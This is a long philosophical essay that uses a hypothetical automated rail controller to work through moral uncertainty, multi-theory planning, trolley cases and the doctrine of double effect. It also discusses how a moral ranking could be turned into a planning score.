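The rules are applicable if they can, in principle, determine how good a choice almost any action would be in any real situation, and if the system can work out a reasonably accurate approximation in practice. A calculation that needed a galaxy's worth of computers and a billion years would not meet the second condition, and neither would one that took the controller a minute if the wagon arrived in ten seconds. The ranking must also cover nearly everything the system might do. If the controller could evaluate only Divert and Wait, it might choose Divert and miss a much better plan. This omission differs from a deliberate gap in the ordering because the controller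 hasn't evaluated the missing plan at all.

Guidance means the rules largely determine what the system does. The system needn't always choose the morally best action, but if the rules strongly favour an action, it should be very likely to take it. A system that gave morality a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8 wouldn't be guided by the rules in this sense. To tell when the rules strongly favour an action, the system needs to know how much better one plan is than another, which it also needs to know to calculate expected value.

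The morality condition requires that the rules have a good claim to be called moral. A system that ranked actions by how many paperclips they produced could meet the other two conditions but fail this one. D'Alessandro allows the rules to come from a popular theory or from training on ordinary moral judgements, and he doesn't require them to be true. A morally aligned system could therefore follow a false theory, which is one of his reasons for prioritizing the prevention of catastrophes when safety and moral alignment conflict.

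The conditions favour different sources. Moral facts most deserve to be called moral, but they are the hardest to apply. Surveys of preferences are easy to apply, but the ranking they produce may not count as moral.

### Uncertainty between theories

A designer who finds several theories plausible could divide their credence, or degree of belief, among them. Suppose the rail controller's designer has a credence of 0.6 in an outcome theory that counts only expected deaths, and 0.4 in a constraint theory that also counts expected deaths but adds a penalty of 10 for killing someone as a means and 2 for killing someone as a side effect. Neither penalty applies when the controller merely fails to save someone.

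| Plan | Outcome theory (0.6) | Constraint theory (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Divert | −1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Block | −1 | −11 | −5 |
| Brake | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The designer could follow the more credible theory, an approach that *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls "My Favorite Theory". The outcome theory ties Divert with Block, so the controller could push the cart, even though the designer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that this is a terrible wrong. Some defenders of the approach would use the next most credible theory to break the tie, and the controller would then choose Divert. But the approach depends on how we count theories. If the designer noticed that the outcome theory was two slightly different theories with a credence of 0.3 each, the constraint theory would become the favourite and the controller would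 choose Brake, even though neither group of theories had changed its ranking of the plans.

Choosing the plan most likely to be right would fix the counting problem but ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters and has three options. The first is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way, yet it seems the sensible choice, even though she is certain it isn't right.

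They propose maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. A plan's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average over theories, weighted by credence. Brake scores −1.5 and Divert −1.8, so the controller should signal the brake. Baum and Slavkovik's general formula for such calculations multiplies the plan's value in each combination of a possible situation and a moral theory by that combination's probability, then adds the results. For Brake, the combinations in which the brake fails contribute 0.6 × 0.3 × −5 = −0.9 on the outcome theory and 0.4 × 0.3 × −5 = −0.6 on the constraint theory.

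One objection is that a moral theory, if true, is necessarily true, so its truth isn't a matter of chance as a brake failure is. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is fixed by necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They add that people may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone who wonders whether a chicken counts as a person might be unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if the right decision depended on which it was.

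Debunking arguments can also change the ranking by changing the designer's credences. Dale and Saad note that such an argument can affect our confidence in a moral view even if it is unsound. With these penalties, Brake beats Divert as long as the credence in the constraint theory is above 0.25. A designer partly persuaded by Greene might lower that credence from 0.4 to 0.2, and the controller should then divert.

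### Can we compare the scales of different theories?

The choice of Brake depends on the size of the penalties. If the penalty for killing as a side effect were 1 instead of 2, Divert would score 0.6 × −1 + 0.4 × −2 = −1.4 and beat Brake. The two plans tie at a penalty of 1.25. But the constraint theory ranks the four plans in the same order with either penalty, so a designer who knew only that order couldn't tell which plan to choose.

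Even if the designer is sure about the penalties, there is still a problem with the units. On the constraint theory, a killing as a side effect carries a penalty of 3, and a death that the controller allows carries a penalty of 1. Dividing all the theory's numbers by 3 would not change any of its rankings, including its rankings of gambles. A killing as a side effect would then carry a penalty of 1, the same as on the outcome theory, and an allowed death would carry a penalty of a third. But Divert would now score −1 and Brake −1.1, so the controller should divert. To choose the units, the designer has to decide whether killing is worse on the constraint theory than on the outcome theory, or letting people die is less bad. The constraint theory's ranking of plans is compatible with both answers.

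MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Compared with utilitarianism, it might give extra weight to the badly off or reduced weight to the well off. A case in which both theories make saving two identical lives twice as good as saving one can't settle this, because the exchange rate it gives between their units depends on whose lives are saved. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a patient who has lived 16 years, the drug is worth √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit and 9 utilitarian ones. For a patient who has lived 64 years, it is worth only about half a prioritarian unit but still 9 utilitarian ones, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

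MacAskill and colleagues think sceptics go too far in concluding that such comparisons are always, or almost always, meaningless. If two views differ only about whether animals have rights, it is natural to assume they attach the same importance to everything else. The controller's two theories differ only about killing, so it is natural to treat an allowed death as equally bad on both, which supports the original figures and the choice of Brake. This reasoning wouldn't help with a theory that didn't count deaths at all.

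For theories that we can't compare, Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory's best option the same score and every theory's worst option the same score. If we set these at 1 and 0, Divert gets a weighted score of 0.937 and Brake gets 0.925, so the controller chooses Divert. But if the cart is out of order, Block is unavailable and Wait becomes the worst option on the constraint theory, which widens the gap between Brake and Divert on that theory. Brake still scores 0.925, but Divert drops to 0.829. The controller now chooses Brake, even though it wouldn't have chosen Block anyway.

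MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise each theory's variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread, because they think this gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence. When applied to the controller's four plans alone, their method also picks Divert and switches to Brake when Block disappears. Equalising the variance over all possible decisions would avoid the switch, but the designer would have to specify what those decisions are.

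### A planner with several moral theories

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, built a planner that uses several moral theories without credences or a common scale. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to new states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Their Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process has a starting state and a fixed number of steps, and adds a set of moral theories ranked by priority.

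Each theory uses its own kind of information to evaluate plans. A utilitarian theory uses numbers and averages them, weighted by probability. A strict rule against stealing uses "true" or "false", and a plan violates it if it carries any chance of theft. The order of priority among theories is lexicographic, which means that even a small difference between plans on a higher-priority theory outweighs any difference on a lower-priority one. The order is also weak, so theories can share a rank when the people in charge are unsure or have no preference between them.

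To choose a plan, they adapt a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. Decision-makers imagine looking back on a decision from each possible outcome and ask whether it was right given what they knew at the time. In their example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 percent chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, because it would have missed the chance to save lives. It would have no such reason if it researched the drug and failed, because the risk was worth taking.

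The planner turns this into arguments. For every history a plan could lead to, it creates an argument that the plan was right. An argument for another plan attacks this one if, on some theory, the other plan's history turned out better and the other plan also had better prospects from the start. A theory with higher priority blocks the attack if it favours the plan under attack. The plan's "non-acceptability" is then

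*N*(plan) = sum over its histories of (probability of the history × number of attacks on its argument).

The planner picks the plan with the lowest total. A total of zero means that no history gives grounds for regret.

In the rail controller example, the planner first discards Wait and Block, because Divert is better than each of them on at least one theory and no worse on the other. If the controller signals the brake and it fails, Divert would have turned out better on the outcome theory and also had fewer expected deaths. This is one attack on a history with probability 0.3, so Brake's non-acceptability is 0.3. If the controller diverts, the history in which the brake would have worked attacks that choice on the constraint theory. Divert has only one history, so its non-acceptability is 1. If the theories rank equally, the planner chooses Brake. If the outcome theory had priority, the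 attack on Divert would fail and the planner would choose Divert.

This method avoids the problem of units because it compares plans separately by each theory's own standard. Brake wins whether the side-effect penalty is 2 or 1. But the method gives a trivial difference as much weight as an enormous one, and its result again depends on how many versions of a theory the designer lists. If the designer listed four slightly different versions of the outcome theory at equal rank, Brake's non-acceptability would rise to 1.2 and the controller would divert.

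The planning algorithm works in two stages. In the first, it roughly estimates how well each theory's standard can be met from each state, then improves the estimates by exploring the states the agent could reach and working backwards. It drops any partial plan if another does better on some standard and at least as well on the rest. In the second stage, once the estimates settle, it lists the histories of the surviving plans and compares their arguments. Kolker and colleagues also describe a version for agents with ordinary goals, which caps the expected cost of a plan. Without a cap, an ethical investment program might bankrupt its owner by giving to charity.

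The planner was tested on a dilemma from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die before the next delivery in 200 minutes. He can wait, or break into his neighbour Carla's house and take her insulin. In each ten-minute step, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying if he has no insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying if he has taken hers.

| Theories and their priority | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
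|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule allowing theft with compensation, then Carla's | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the figure of 0.109 is above zero because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. But under their own rule, an attack requires an alternative with better prospects, and Hal has none, because this plan has the same expected results as the one chosen when his welfare comes first. His death would be a risk worth taking, like the failed drug research. The attacks must therefore come from Carla's theory, in the histories that go badly for her. Kolker and colleagues also report that non-acceptability partly recovers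 when Hal can pay compensation, but Carla's welfare has a lower priority in that run, so compensation may not explain the whole improvement.

Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The experiment shows that the planner responds to changes in the theories and their priority. Its only evidence that the resulting plans are good is that the plan to steal matches intuition when Hal and Carla count equally.

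The people who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators and those it affects, still choose the theories and priorities. If Hal and Carla had to approve it, each would have a strong reason to put their own welfare first, and the choice of whose welfare comes first would alone determine whether Hal breaks into the house.

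## Does the route matter when the result is the same?

The constraint theory in the last section penalised killing someone as a means more heavily than killing someone as a side effect. This assumes that Divert and Block differ morally, although each kills one worker and saves five. The argument for a moral difference starts from pairs of examples that most people judge differently despite equal numbers of deaths and survivors.

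Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. Rioters will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime. The judge can't find the culprit, but he could frame an innocent man and have him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards one person rather than five, and most of us are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Everybody she asked said the surgeon may not do this.

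### Starting a harmful sequence or letting one run

Foot explains the difference by the duties in conflict. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, and a positive duty is a duty to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should cause the least injury he can. The judge must weigh a negative duty towards the innocent man against a positive duty towards the hostages, and negative duties are generally stricter. For example, nobody may commit murder even to get food for their own starving children.

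An agent allows a death, in the sense that matters here, when the events leading to it are already under way and the agent could step in but doesn't. Doing nothing doesn't always count as allowing. If an actor fails to turn up for a performance, we say he spoiled it, not that he allowed someone else to spoil it. To test a route, we therefore ask whether the chain of causes leading to the death was already heading towards that person or whether the agent directed it at them. The but-for test couldn't distinguish these cases, because it counted waiting as a cause of the five deaths.

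The controller isn't driving the wagon, so if it waits, or if it signals the brake and the brake fails, five people die in a sequence it didn't start. Divert and Block each cause the death of someone the wagon was not going to hit. The test therefore separates Wait and Brake from Divert and Block, but it doesn't distinguish Divert from Block. A designer who uses this test to rank Block low has to rank Divert low too.

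Thomson originally thought the bystander case was a reason to reject Foot's explanation. Like the surgeon, a bystander at the switch would kill one person to avoid letting five die, but Thomson thought he may throw the switch. In 2008 she changed her mind. Her argument, which Kamm (2013) sets out in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, gives the bystander a third option of turning the trolley onto himself. He may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead, and morality doesn't require him to die for strangers, so he should let the five die if he is unwilling to die himself. Thomson concluded that a bystander with only the usual two options may not turn the trolley either. Kamm disagrees. She thinks a bystander may turn it if the five would have a legitimate complaint about the trolley hitting them, even though he doesn't owe them a rescue.

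Foot's explanation also seems to permit too much. Kamm imagines a driver who can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path. The driver would otherwise kill five people, so by Foot's reasoning he should kill the one, but toppling the man seems as wrong as taking the young man's organs. Thomson had raised a related problem with a surgeon whose five patients need organs because he poisoned them. If he lets them die, he will have killed them, but he still must not cut up the visitor. Likewise, the controller couldn't justify Block by pointing out that its own mistake had released the wagon.

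Killing and letting die can differ morally in some cases without differing in all. This is the best answer to philosophers who deny any moral difference, among whom Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* names James Rachels, Michael Tooley and Jonathan Bennett. They have a point about some cases, since a man who starves his child to death is as guilty as one who poisons it. Foot had already given this answer in an earlier paper, where she wrote that there is something wrong with us for letting distant strangers starve, but that it would be nonsense to put that on a par with sending them poisoned food.

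### The doctrine of double effect

Ranking Divert above Block requires a distinction between ways of killing. The oldest candidate goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own life. Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, under which we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that we may not cause as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which requires an act to meet four conditions.

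| Condition | Divert | Block |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or at least indifferent | Met, since switching points harms nobody in itself | Met if the act is "moving a cart", but doubtful if it is "pushing a worker in front of a wagon" |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | Met, since the controller only wants the wagon off the line | Not met, since the controller plans on the fatal collision |
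| The bad effect doesn't produce the good one | Met, since the five would live even if the siding worker escaped | Not met, since the collision saves the five |
| There is a proportionately grave reason to accept the bad effect | Met, with five lives against one | Met, with five lives against one |

The third condition tests whether the harm is one of the causes on the route to the rescue.

Brake meets all four conditions, because signalling a brake has no bad effect of its own. Wait is harder to classify. A controller that waits doesn't use anyone's death as a means and needn't intend one, but five deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of sparing one person. Someone who thinks the controller may still wait has to add something like Foot's distinction, which isn't part of double effect.

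The New Catholic Encyclopedia's wording adds that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Brake has a 0.7 chance of achieving that, but the doctrine doesn't specify how high the chance must be to rule out Divert. Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the harm small. That counts in favour of Brake, although the five workers, not the controller, would bear the extra risk.

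The traditional Catholic form of the doctrine forbids Block absolutely, so the controller couldn't push the cart even to save five thousand people. Some secular versions only require a stronger justification for a death used as a means than for the same death as a side effect. These suit a moral ordering better because they allow penalties like the constraint theory's 10 and 2, though they don't supply the figures.

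Foot, who once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, explains its appeal without assuming that intentions matter in themselves. If the man on the side track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and escaped, the driver wouldn't jump down and kill him. But if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way. Deaths that a plan needs are therefore more certain than deaths it only risks. Suppose each of the controller's potential victims has a 20 percent chance of jumping clear, and the cart can't stop the wagon without the worker's weight. Divert's expected deaths fall to 0.8, while Block's rise to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, because the five die whenever the worker escapes. Foot sets this difference in certainty aside as a defence of the doctrine, since the question is whether the difference in aim matters when the deaths are equally certain.

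Foot's main objection is a case in which a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The sixth patient's death is of no use to anyone, so it is a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Defenders can answer that double effect was never meant to excuse every side effect. In another of Foot's examples, merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil are murderers, though they only want the money. This answer is fair, but the gas saves five lives for one, just as Divert does. If making the gas is wrong, double effect can at most explain what is wrong with Block, and can't by itself explain why Divert is permissible.

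### The closeness problem

The controller could also try to evade the doctrine by describing its intention narrowly. Assume again that the cart stops the wagon only because of the worker's weight. The controller might claim to intend only that the loaded cart be in the wagon's way. It could argue that the five would still live if the worker miraculously survived the crash, so the worker's death is a side effect and not a means of saving them.

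Foot gives an example of how odd such reasoning can get. A fat man leading a party of potholers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thinks supporters of double effect would rightly reject this, because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him for the doctrine to separate the two. But she doesn't know how to define "too close". McMahan (1994) writes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if it covers only effects that are strictly necessary for the agent's purpose.

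A causal model alone won't settle the matter. The diagram in the first section treated the crushing of the occupied cart and the worker's death as a single event *C*. Suppose we give the death its own variable *K*, with *K* = *C*. If we then set *K* to 0 and leave *C* alone, the five still live, so the intervention that counted against Block now counts in its favor, even though both diagrams describe the same crash.

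Warren Quinn's restatement of the doctrine avoids having to measure closeness. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and whether the involvement harms them. If so, the agent harms by direct agency, even if the harm itself doesn't help the plan. In Block, the controller wants the worker's body in the wagon's path and the worker dies from being there, so the controller can't defend the act by saying "I intended only the cart's position". In Divert, the controller has no use for the siding worker. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) argues that direct agency is harder to justify because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. Direct agency isn't always wrong, but it needs a larger benefit to outweigh it. In a companion paper, Quinn defends the separate claim that harmful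 action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, so on his view the controller has one reason to avoid Divert and two to avoid Block.

Quinn's version has a gap. Suppose the cart is heavy enough to stop the wagon by itself and a worker is asleep in it. The controller's plan needs only the cart, and an empty one would work just as well. The controller doesn't involve the worker in order to further its purpose, so his death comes from indirect agency and Block ranks level with Divert. Many people will still think that rolling a sleeping man in front of a wagon is much worse than switching the points. A follower of Quinn can either accept this ranking, because the controller isn't using anybody, or look for a second principle.

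Another worry is that Quinn's distinction covers too many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. He involves himself directly in what kills him, and Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved him onto it, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. Double effect was supposed to explain why the soldier's sacrifice is permissible, but Quinn's version can't do so by calling his death a side effect. Quinn's reason for the distinction may still answer this worry, since the soldier doesn't presume that anyone else's life is available to him, as a person who shoved him would.

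### Do intentions make an act impermissible?

A deeper objection to the doctrine, made by both Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, is that intending harm can't by itself make an act impermissible, although it bears on how we judge the person who acts. Kamm describes a driver who turns his trolley away from five people only because his enemy is standing on the other track. He intends the enemy's death, and is a worse man for it, but turning the trolley is still permissible. A passenger who could stop him shouldn't, since five people would then die merely because of his ugly motive.

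This undermines the second of Mangan's conditions, but the third doesn't depend on the second. In the driver's case, the enemy's death does nothing to save the five, however much the driver wants it, whereas in Block the rescue depends on the collision, whatever the controller's motives. A designer who agrees with Thomson and Scanlon can therefore ignore intentions and judge plans by whether they use someone's death as a means to their goal.

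Quinn's version is more open to objection, because the presumption that makes direct agency offensive is an attitude of the agent. *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1998), by Reibetanz, argues that people can perform some clearly permissible actions for the same reasons Quinn finds objectionable. If those reasons made an action wrong, the permissible actions would be wrong too, and the doctrine would fail to explain the cases it was meant to explain. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, keeps Quinn's distinction and offers a new rationale for it.

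Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right, intentions matter when deciding which controllers to build. Imagine two controllers that both switch the points, one to save the five and the other because its program scores the siding worker's death as a gain. They carry out the same plan, Divert, which is equally permissible in both cases, so the second controller's intention is no reason to rank the plan lower. But if the worker jumped clear, the second controller would look for another way to kill him, which is an excellent reason not to build it.

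### Harm that flows from the rescue

Kamm's own test does not depend on the agent's intentions. According to the review of *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she finds every version of double effect indefensible and wants a principle that permits turning the trolley but forbids the hospital's gas, even though both deaths are side effects.

In Kamm's analysis, the cases differ in how each death is related to the good of saving the five. If nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's turning away is itself their becoming safe, rather than a cause of it. The same movement then kills the one person, so the harm results from the rescue. The gas, by contrast, is only a cause of the patients' recovery, and it kills the sixth patient directly.

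Her Principle of Permissible Harm generalises this. An act is permissible if the greater good leads to the lesser harm, or if the harm comes from a part of that good or from something that amounts to it, like the trolley's turning away. An act is impermissible if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or if it causes a harm that in turn produces the good. The principle is less strict when the harm comes about indirectly. For example, Kamm thinks the hospital could use the gas if it were harmless but stirred up air currents that carried germs to another patient.

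Divert passes because the rescue occurs when the wagon leaves the line, and the siding worker's death comes after that. Block fails because pushing the cart is a mere means, and the collision that kills the worker is what stops the wagon. Block also fails with the heavy cart. In that case the worker's presence does not help stop the wagon, but a mere means to the rescue still kills him directly. Brake causes no harm even when it fails, and Wait doesn't harm anyone in the relevant sense, so neither violates the principle.

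A causal diagram may need an extra variable to show where the death occurs relative to the rescue. Suppose the controller could send a second wagon to knock the first one off the line, and the second wagon would run over a worker on its way. With one variable for the action and one for each death, the diagram is the same as Divert's. If we add a variable for the first wagon leaving the line, the diagrams differ, because the path to the worker's death passes through that event in Divert but branches off before it in the two-wagon plan. Kamm doubts that people would accept the two-wagon plan, even though it involves nothing more violent than turning a trolley.

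Kamm suggests that the route matters morally because of how it relates the victim to the people saved. When we turn the trolley, one person takes the place of others as the victim. When we topple a man in front of it or send in a second trolley, we treat the person harmed as subordinate to the people we save, either by using him or by counting direct harm to him as less important than their need for the means of saving them. She presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't develop it in the lectures. Without some such justification, her principle may only summarize her verdicts without giving anyone else a reason to share them.

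Kamm also admits that the principle fails in some cases. Suppose a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley will press a switch that stops the tractor as it turns away towards the one person. Turning the trolley seems permissible. But until the switch is pressed, the tractor still threatens the five, so the trolley's moving away doesn't amount to their being safe, and the principle doesn't allow turning it. Kamm responds that removing a threat is still different from a mere means, even when other threats remain. This handles the tractor case, but it makes the principle longer and a little harder to guess in advance.

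### The loop

Thomson's loop case, from the first section, challenges every test based on whether the death is a means. Without the man on the loop, the trolley would come back round to the five. Thomson proposes that an agent uses someone only if the rescue would have been impossible had that person ceased to exist just beforehand. By this test, the surgeon uses the young man. The bystander uses nobody in the ordinary switch case, but he uses the man on the track in the loop case.

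For the controller, let *H* stand for the wagon hitting the worker on a looped siding. The equations become *H* = *D* and *F* = 1 − max(*H*, *C*). If the controller diverts and we set *H* to 0, the five die, as they do in Block when we set *C* to 0. The third condition of double effect therefore forbids both looped Divert and Block. On Quinn's version, looped Divert is direct agency, at least if the controller turns the wagon in order to hit the worker.

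Thomson thinks an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference, so she concludes that the idea of using people doesn't explain the trolley cases. A defender of double effect can reply that the extra track makes the rescue depend on the man, who becomes the only thing keeping the five alive. Thomson herself reports that some people feel more uneasy about the loop than about the case without it. I don't think the defender's reply is obviously worse than Thomson's claim, and people who start with different views of double effect probably won't persuade each other here.

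Kamm accepts Thomson's verdict and explains it by why the collision is needed. Turning the trolley removes every threat the five faced before anyone acted. The only remaining danger is the trolley's return, which the turn itself created, and hitting the man keeps that danger from undoing the rescue. Her principle would still forbid giving the trolley an extra push to make sure it hits him. It may also forbid turning the trolley in a variant where hitting the man stops a tractor that was already heading for the five, because the collision then removes a threat that the turn did not create.

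Thomson's own solution relies on rights. The bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and because his means of doing so don't infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he isn't hurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a track wrongs nobody if it happens to miss the man there. On this view, Divert and looped Divert are both permissible, and Block is impermissible if pushing a cart with someone in it is like shoving him, whatever the cart weighs.

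Two weak points remain. Thomson says it isn't clear to her why redirecting threats should be exempt, and she adopts the exemption because it is plausible and fits the cases. Others also tell her that a bystander may cross the victim's land, or borrow his nail file, if he has to do so to work the switch, so only the infringement of a serious right can rule out a rescue. Wheeling someone a few metres in a cart is usually a minor imposition. To condemn Block, we have to say that wheeling him into a wagon's path is a different and far more serious infringement, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning that it kills him.

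### Are these judgements only rules of thumb?

Act consequentialists, who hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, can accept that Block feels worse without agreeing that it is worse. They argue that people who decide to kill one person for the good of others are usually mistaken about the benefits, so a strong aversion to such killing saves lives overall. They say this aversion persists even in imaginary cases where the benefits are certain.

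The railway case gives this reply some support. Suppose each plan to stop or turn the wagon works with probability *p*. If the points fail in Divert, the wagon kills the five, but the siding worker survives. If the cart fails to stop the wagon in Block, all six die. Expected deaths are 5 − 4*p* for Divert and 6 − 5*p* for Block, so Block is worse by 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.9, expected deaths are 1.4 for Divert and 1.5 for Block. A designer who cared only about the number of deaths, and who expected the controller to overestimate its chances of success, would have a reason to discourage plans that harm someone first and rescue others afterwards.

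There are also reasons to distrust the judgements themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose a driver turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. If we say that he intended the workman's death, but that someone who turned it to save five people didn't, then we are using our moral verdict to decide whether the death was intended or a side effect, and we can't also use that distinction to justify the verdict. *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* adds that almost nobody shares some of the judgements on which Kamm's argument depends, which is a serious problem for a method that tests principles against them.

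The best reply to the rule-of-thumb account is that it has trouble explaining how firm the central judgements are. Thomson stipulates that her surgeon's transplants always work, and people still refuse to let him operate. They object because the young man's body is his own, not because they see his refusal as a useful obstacle to medical error. Consequentialists can say, correctly, that people can't switch off habits of judgement on request, but this would explain away any moral conviction, including the conviction that five deaths are worse than one. The Knobe effect is also less of a threat to a test stated in causal terms, because whether the five would survive if the workman jumped clear doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the driver.

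So the consequentialist reply is strongest against Kamm's finer distinctions, where few people have a firm view to begin with. It is weakest against the bare contrast between the surgeon and the tram driver. (Some consequentialists accept the contrast and count the way a death comes about as part of the outcome, which gives up the claim that the two results are the same.)

### If only some of the distinctions hold

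The controller's designer doesn't need all of these distinctions to be sound. The table gives the ranking if only one of them is sound, every outcome is certain, and the plans otherwise differ only in the number of deaths.

| The only distinction that matters | Ordinary Divert and Block | Divert on a looped siding | Block with a heavy cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing and allowing | Tied | Level with both | Level with both |
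| Double effect, including Quinn's version | Divert higher | Level with Block | Level with Divert |
| Kamm's principle | Divert higher | Level with Divert | Level with ordinary Block |
| Thomson's 1985 account | Divert higher | Level with Divert | Level with ordinary Block |
| None of them | Tied | Level with both | Level with both |

No row puts Block above Divert. A designer who gives any credence to double effect, Kamm's principle or Thomson's account therefore has a reason to rank Divert higher, and the other rows give no reason against doing so. Every row also puts Brake above Wait, because none of these distinctions counts against signalling a brake. Both conclusions hold even if the loop case refutes double effect or nobody solves the closeness problem.

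The ranking of Divert relative to Wait is less certain. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, as Thomson came to think in the bystander's case, Wait ranks above Divert, and Brake ranks above both. If killing is only somewhat worse than letting die, Divert stays above Wait but may drop below Brake, since the expected deaths from Divert and Brake differ by only 0.5. None of the philosophers discussed here says how many extra deaths the controller should risk to avoid killing the worker in the siding.

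## Can a ranking of paths be turned into a score?

Most planning programs cannot use a moral ranking directly. They assign numbers to what might happen and choose the plan with the highest total, so the controller's designer needs a score that orders the plans as the ranking does.

If every outcome is certain, the designer can turn a complete ordering of a finite list of histories into a score by giving each better history a higher number. This doesn't work for an ordering with gaps, as the ice cream example showed. It also assumes that the moral view in question amounts to a ranking of outcomes, which some philosophers deny. And many learning agents receive their score one step at a time, which is a much tighter restriction than it sounds.

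### Putting the route into the outcome

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), distinguished a culmination outcome, which is only the end state, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led to it. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host gave her the most comfortable chair, yet refuse to take it herself. She would end up in the same chair whether she was given it or took it, so a ranking of comprehensive outcomes can express her preference, but a ranking of end states can't. Divert and Block also both end with one worker dead and five alive, but their comprehensive outcomes differ.

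Philosophers including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have used this broad idea of an outcome to "consequentialise" moral theories that seem to be about more than results, restating them in terms of consequences. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, the Footian Procedure, which ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids. In Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore says the approach is attractive because it is compelling to think that agents should rank the worlds they could bring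 about and then bring about the highest. A planning program works in much the same way.

Adding broken promises to the list of bad consequences isn't always enough. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so Abe should break his according to a score that counts them all, which conflicts with common sense. The usual remedy is to give each agent a separate ranking, in which the agent's own broken promises weigh more than other people's. A controller would need the same remedy. If its score counted every person used as a means anywhere on the railway, the controller would push one occupied cart to stop a second controller from pushing two.

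Even with a separate ranking for each agent, the controller may still push an occupied cart to prevent itself from pushing more later. If its score penalizes it equally for each occupied cart it ever pushes, it will push one today to avoid pushing two tomorrow. Someone who thinks this is also wrong needs value to be relative to times as well as agents, which *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* includes in its description of the method.

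### What is gained and what is lost

The main practical gain from a score is a way to handle chance. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory for this reason, using its verdicts in cases of certainty to work out what it implies when information is imperfect. On the constraint theory from earlier, killing one person as a side effect is as bad as letting three people die. A designer could get that figure from a judgement about a case without chance, in which diverting the wagon would save exactly three. If the brake works with probability *p*, Brake then scores −5 × (1 − *p*), which beats Divert's −3 whenever *p* is above 0.4. This assumes that the theory treats risk by averaging, a further moral claim that the theory's supporters might reject.

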